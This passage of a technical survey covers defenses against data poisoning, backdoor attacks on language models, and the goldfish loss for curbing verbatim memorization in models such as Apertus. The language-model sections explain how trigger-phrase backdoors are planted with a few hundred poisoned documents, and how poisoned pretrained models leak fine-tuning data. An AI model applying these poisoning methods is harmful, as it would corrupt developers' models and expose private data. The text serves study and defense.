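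Differential privacy noise did better, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the victim model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The experiment limited the length of the gradient per batch instead of per example, so it did not provide differential privacy's formal guarantee. An attacker who knows how much noise the victim uses can also weaken the defense by adding similar noise while preparing the poison.

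A few months later, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, turned their attack into a defense. The victim splits each training batch into pretend targets and pretend poisons, runs a short version of the attack on them, and then trains on the result with the correct labels. This desensitizes the model to poison. The victim has an advantage over a real attacker because they can attack the exact model they are training, while the attacker must use a stand-in.

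In 20 trials against networks trained from scratch, the defense reduced the success rate of *Witches' Brew* from 90% to zero and that of MetaPoison from 69.5% to 10%. The trials were a proper test because the attacker knew about the defense and had retrained their own model with it.

The defense reduces accuracy somewhat and makes training much slower. In a CIFAR-10 test where the victim retrained only the last layer, it cut the success of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 10%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 89% and the run took 40 minutes instead of eight. Two ordinary filters stopped the same attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy, though Geiping and colleagues had set them up with the exact number of poisons to look for. Against backdoors that use a small patch of noise, a version of the defense that needs much less computation also helped. Pasting random patches from other training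 images into each picture reduced the attack's success from 70% to 26% and hardly affected accuracy.

Four years later, in the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe *Witches' Brew* as state-of-the-art and targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against." They recommend conventional security for the training data, such as access controls and records of where each item came from. Geiping and colleagues had similarly written in their 2020 appendix that the best protection is to secure the whole data pipeline.

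A victim who discovers the poison after training could retrain without it, but this is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to be a cheaper way to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Researchers have tested such methods on *Witches' Brew*, which is suitable because they know exactly which images are poisoned and can check whether the model classifies the target correctly again. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses it as one of three test attacks and cites earlier work on how hard its effects are to undo. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that current methods offer little benefit over retraining and are not yet "ready for prime time."

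Victims are also unlikely to find every poisoned example. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods degrade rapidly when the victim has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Unlearning can even set off an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds clean-label poison along with examples that mask its effect, so the model behaves normally at first. The attack takes effect when the victim later deletes the masking examples at the attacker's request.

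### Poisoning language models

According to the NIST taxonomy, researchers had tested nearly all of these targeted attacks only on images. Gradient matching is harder on text because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) works around this by assigning every position in a text a probability for each possible token. These probabilities can change gradually, so the search can adjust them until the gradient has the right direction, again measured by cosine similarity. The attacker then draws actual tokens from the adjusted probabilities.

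Bouaziz and colleagues used this to make language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data. They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and needed to poison less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. The owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's most likely continuations. For a model not trained on the dataset, the probability of the match they observed was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked even better, but a developer who blocks verbatim recitation could filter it out. The method requires knowing the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. Making a model produce a secret response of random tokens is also much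 more limited than controlling its answers to users about a subject.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested cruder attacks than Witches' Brew, on a larger scale than any earlier backdoor study. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

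Souly and colleagues argue that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters, rather than the percentage researchers had usually reported, which suggests that bigger datasets are safer. On their account, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to insert a document. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning existing models, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The results in *Witches' Brew* are consistent with this. It took 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and about 640 on ImageNet, which is some 25 times larger, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm the pattern.

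Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and more complicated behavior might take more documents. Unlike the pictures in *Witches' Brew*, the poisoned documents don't look normal, so a filter for nonsense text might catch many of them.

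### Poisoning a pretrained model

Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on private data, so an attacker can poison the model instead of the data. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, including Geiping, used this to make the private data easier to detect. The attacker has some records and wants to know whether the victim used them. Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it to perform unusually badly on these records but normally on other data. Fine-tuning then improves the model's performance much more on the records the victim has than on the attacker's other records, so the attacker can easily tell them apart.

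They tried this on CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and fine-tuned it on half of ImageNet. When the test was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the images not used in fine-tuning, it correctly identified 18.8% of those that were used if the pretrained model was clean, and 50.3% if it was poisoned. The fine-tuned model was almost equally accurate in both cases, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect anything.

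For language models, the opposite approach worked better. The attacker first makes the model memorize the records. Fine-tuning then strengthens memorization of the records in the victim's data and weakens it for the rest. For one collection of personal details, the detection rate rose from 4.9% to 87.4% at the same false alarm rate. The model had only 125 million parameters, and each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. Such repetition makes memorization much more likely.

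## The goldfish loss: training a language model that does not recite its sources

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. During training it reads a passage, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is small if the actual next token got a high probability. For a passage of $L$ tokens, with $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ for everything before it, the standard loss is

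$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta).$$

Learning grammar and facts lowers the loss on many passages at once. But the loss on any single passage is lowest when the model predicts every token with near certainty, and a model that does so can recite the passage from its opening words, which is called verbatim memorization.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a model can recite. They mixed excerpts from public-domain books into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters, then prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The largest model had seen 500 of the excerpts 128 times each, and for 248 of these it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) without error. No model recited even 50 tokens of an excerpt it had seen fewer than eight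 times.

Reciting a copyrighted book is a legal problem, and Xu and colleagues cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example of the resulting disputes. Hans and colleagues point out that customers are also at risk, because they may unknowingly publish someone else's text or code. In 2024, Hans and colleagues considered it unresolved whether a company may even distribute a model that can regenerate copyrighted work. A model might also repeat personal details from its training data to strangers.

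Geiping had already studied copying in image generators. He co-wrote *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2023), led by Gowthami Somepalli, which showed that these generators sometimes reproduce training images. Somepalli also co-wrote the goldfish paper.

### Skipping tokens in the loss

The goldfish loss leaves some of the tokens out of the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta).$$

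The mask $G$ has a 1 for each token included in the loss and a 0 for each token the training program skips, and $|G|$ is the number included. The program skips about one token in $k$, so with $k = 4$ the loss covers about three quarters of the tokens. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them.

When the model later reproduces the passage, it soon reaches a token that it never learned to predict there, so it must predict that token from general patterns of language. A wrong prediction changes the context for every token after it, so the output tends to drift away from the original text.

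Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a calculation. Suppose a model has memorized a passage and gets each token right with probability 0.999. The chance of reciting 256 tokens without a mistake is 0.999²⁵⁶, or 77.40%. Now suppose every third token was skipped in training, and the model guesses those correctly with probability 0.95. The chance falls to 1.06%, because about 85 guesses all have to be right. For 16 tokens there are only about five guesses, so the chance falls only from 98.41% to 75.26%. The loss should therefore protect a chapter much better than a phone number. Protection also depends heavily on how easy the skipped tokens are to guess. If the model got them right only half the time, the chance of reciting 16 tokens would be about 2.5%.

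### Choosing the tokens by hashing

Choosing which tokens to skip at random fails when a text appears more than once. With $k = 4$ and a new random choice each time, a model that sees a document 50 times trains on each token about 37 times, so it eventually learns the whole passage. Always skipping every fourth token of the training sequence also fails, because web pages often carry the same article with different headlines and advertisements, which shift the text so that different tokens are skipped in each copy.

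Hans and colleagues therefore use the text itself to determine which tokens to skip. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The program hashes the $h$ tokens before each position, scales the result to between 0 and 1, and skips the token at that position if the scaled number is below $1/k$. Wherever the same $h$ tokens occur, the program makes the same decision about the token after them.

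The choice of $h$ is a compromise. If it is too small, the model may never learn some common phrases. With $h = 7$, for example, it might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power". If $h$ is too large, there is too little text to hash at the start of a document, and one changed token affects the decisions at many later positions. Hans and colleagues use $h = 13$. Sequences of 13 tokens are rare enough that other researchers treat a match between training and test data as a sign of leakage.

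Geiping had helped develop a similar technique for *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It uses a hash of the preceding text to determine which words the model should favor, so that a detector can later recognize the model's output. Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing the text before hashing, as in the watermarking work, so that an unusual space or a soft hyphen doesn't change the mask.

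### Tests on small and large models

Hans and colleagues designed their first test to make a model memorize. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, an existing 7-billion-parameter model, for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. They then gave it the beginning of each article and compared its continuation with the real one. The model reproduced 84 of the articles exactly when trained with the standard loss, and none when trained with the goldfish loss at $k = 4$.

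Exact matches miss partial copying, so the researchers also used Rouge-L. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's output and the real text, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the real text. If the real text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the dog sat on a mat", they share "the sat on mat", which is four words out of six, or 0.67. An exact copy scores 1. The sequences the goldfish model shared with the articles were about twice as long as those of a model that had never seen them, so by this measure it did retain something.

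The second test was closer to normal training. Hans and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text, and mixed in 2,000 Wikipedia passages 50 times each. With $k = 3$ or $k = 4$, the model's Rouge-L scores on these passages mostly overlapped with those of a model that had not trained on them. The results also supported the guessing explanation. With the hashed mask and $k = 4$, the model first departed from the passage at a skipped token 81.4% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

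The model still learned from the articles. Scores on standard benchmarks did not differ systematically between the two losses, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding Wikipedia to the training data helped the goldfish models as much as the standard one. However, skipped tokens take computing time but teach the model less. With $k = 4$, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion, and Hans and colleagues found that it then predicts new text about as well as a standard model trained on 20 billion.

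The goldfish paper left open whether the method would work for much larger models, which memorize more. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested this with AxoNN, training software created by two of the goldfish paper's authors, so it is not fully independent evidence. The experiments continued the training of existing Llama models on long Wikipedia articles and counted an article as memorized if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. Models with up to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of the articles after six passes. Two models with 70 billion parameters memorized 47% and 67% after six passes, and about 5% after one. Removing duplicates from the training data, the usual remedy, may therefore be less effective for large models, since they may memorize text they see only once.

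With the goldfish loss, memorization in the 70B models stayed close to the level for articles left out of the experiment. It rose slightly in a 405B model, probably because that model had learned the skipped tokens when Meta first trained it. These runs used $k = 2$, which skips half the tokens and would be expensive for a full training run.

### Attackers who already have part of the text

The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee, so Hans and colleagues tested two attacks on it. The first, membership inference, tries to determine whether a text was used in training. A simple version checks whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of unused texts were wrongly flagged, this test identified over 95% of the training texts for the standard model, but less than 10% for the goldfish models with $k = 3$ and $k = 4$.

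A better version also compresses the text with zlib, an ordinary compression program, to account for texts that are easy for any model to predict. It still caught well over 60% at the same false alarm rate, for every goldfish setting tested. This is unsurprising, because the model trains on most of the tokens in each document. If someone's medical record is in the data, the loss may keep the model from reciting the record without hiding that it was there. A publisher could find this useful, since a model that never recites a book might still show signs of having trained on it.

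The second attack starts from the opening of a training text and uses beam search, which follows the 30 most promising continuations at once instead of committing to one guess at each skipped token. The correct token is often among the likely candidates, and once it is in place, the model can continue the memorized text. The model with $k = 3$ resisted this attack, but at larger $k$ beam search recovered more than ordinary generation did, and the gap grew with $k$.

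### Apertus

Apertus, a family of open language models developed by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, was the first test of the goldfish loss in full-scale training. The technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling and used the goldfish loss to limit recitation of the remaining data.

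They used a much lighter mask than in the original experiments, with $k = 50$ and $h = 50$, so the loss skips only 2% of the tokens. One sentence of the report describes the mask as randomly sampled for each batch, but the algorithm in its appendix computes a hashed mask once, during data preparation.

To test for memorization, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added book excerpts to the training data between one and 128 times each. They prompted the finished models with up to 5,000 tokens from the start of an excerpt, where Xu and colleagues had found that models recite best, and used Rouge-L to measure how much the next 500 tokens overlapped with the original. The 70B model scored 0.178 on excerpts it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18 because they share common words, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*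 (2026) counts 0.5 or more as high overlap.

Scores this low can simply result from repetitive output. When Apertus always chose the most likely next token, it often got stuck in loops, which won't match the text of a book. The team therefore repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. This made the output about as varied as real prose, and the scores stayed at the baseline. They did not report a beam search, although the original results suggest that it could recover memorized text when the mask uses $k = 50$.

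The result is better than the simple calculation suggests. It predicts that skipping one token in 50 would reduce the chance of reciting 500 tokens only from 61% to 37%. Either Apertus guesses the skipped tokens correctly much less than 95% of the time, or something besides the mask kept it from memorizing.

A second Apertus trained on the same data with the standard loss would settle this, but the report doesn't include one. The closest controls are Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 83 billion tokens in the same setup as Xu and colleagues' book experiments. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained each size once with the standard loss and once with the goldfish loss. The goldfish loss kept Rouge-L scores low at every size, although they still rose slightly in the 8B model for the most repeated excerpts. The light mask clearly works in an 8B model and had little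 effect on benchmark results. But 83 billion tokens are only about half a percent of Apertus's training data, and the model may have forgotten many excerpts in the full run while training on trillions of other tokens. The report also has no such control for the 70B model.

Of 10,672 excerpts, 22 still had a Rouge-L of at least 0.7, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works appear all over the web in slightly different versions. The excerpts had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, while other copies break their lines elsewhere. A different space at the start of a word can also change how the software divides it into tokens. Any such difference changes the hash, so the program skips different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn the whole text by combining the copies.

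Hans and colleagues had introduced hashing to deal with varying copies, so this is a failure at the method's main task. The long window probably made it worse, because a 50-token window always contains a line break in these excerpts, while a 13-token window would often fit between two line breaks. The published algorithm also hashes the tokens as they are, without the standardization Hans and colleagues had recommended. The 22 excerpts are in the public domain, but copyrighted texts such as popular song lyrics and news stories also circulate in many versions.

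The Swiss team kept the method for Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that they left the settings unchanged and extended the skipping to image and audio tokens, which the new models also learn to predict in the first stage of training. The evaluation chapter has no section on memorization this time, so it's unclear whether the extra training weakened the protection or whether the loss works for images and sound.

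### Other ways to reduce memorization

A developer can also act after training, by filtering the model's output or making it unlearn certain texts. Hernández-Cano and colleagues decided against relying on these methods because a filter leaves the text inside the model, and unlearning works only if the developer knows what to remove, as with poisoned images. They also cite attacks that recovered thousands of training examples by fine-tuning finished models, including GPT-4, on a small dataset.

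Fine-tuning on private data carries its own risk of memorization, because the datasets are small and models go through them several times. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) compared the goldfish loss with n-gram regularization, which penalizes the model for becoming much more confident about a short phrase than it was before fine-tuning. This requires running the original model alongside the new one. Across six models with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters, the share of memorized samples averaged about 18% without protection, 6.05% with the goldfish loss and 5.45% with n-gram regularization. The two methods reduced performance by similar amounts, and the goldfish loss did slightly better on one model, Mistral 7B.

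This comparison put the goldfish loss at a disadvantage. A sample counted as memorized if the model reproduced just 20 tokens, and skipping tokens helps least with short passages. Slack and Al Moubayed also say they chose the dropped tokens at random. If they made a new random choice on each of up to eight passes through the data, they tested the variant that Hans and colleagues had warned against.

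Another approach is to find the risky texts in advance. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained a classifier that uses the original model to predict which sequences that model will memorize during fine-tuning. One useful predictor is how much a single training step on a sequence lowers its loss. For general web text, the 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk contained 92% to 99% of the sequences the models later memorized. For chatbot conversations, even the top 10% contained only 32% to 38%. Removing the riskiest sequences substantially reduced memorization and hardly affected performance. However, the model learns nothing from the removed sequences, whereas the goldfish loss still uses most of each text. Borkar and colleagues also found that each doubling of model size raised the memorization rate by roughly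 31% to 78%.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) proposes a correction that is applied while an already trained model generates text. The method compares the model with a similar one that was trained on less of the sensitive text, and finds tokens that only the first model predicts confidently. From these it calculates a pattern in the model's internal activity that tends to accompany recitation. During generation, it checks for this pattern and adjusts the activity only when the signal is strong. This suppressed memorization about as well as strong existing methods and took 10 to 100 times less computation than those that rely on optimization. But it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open model like Apertus could run it without the correction.
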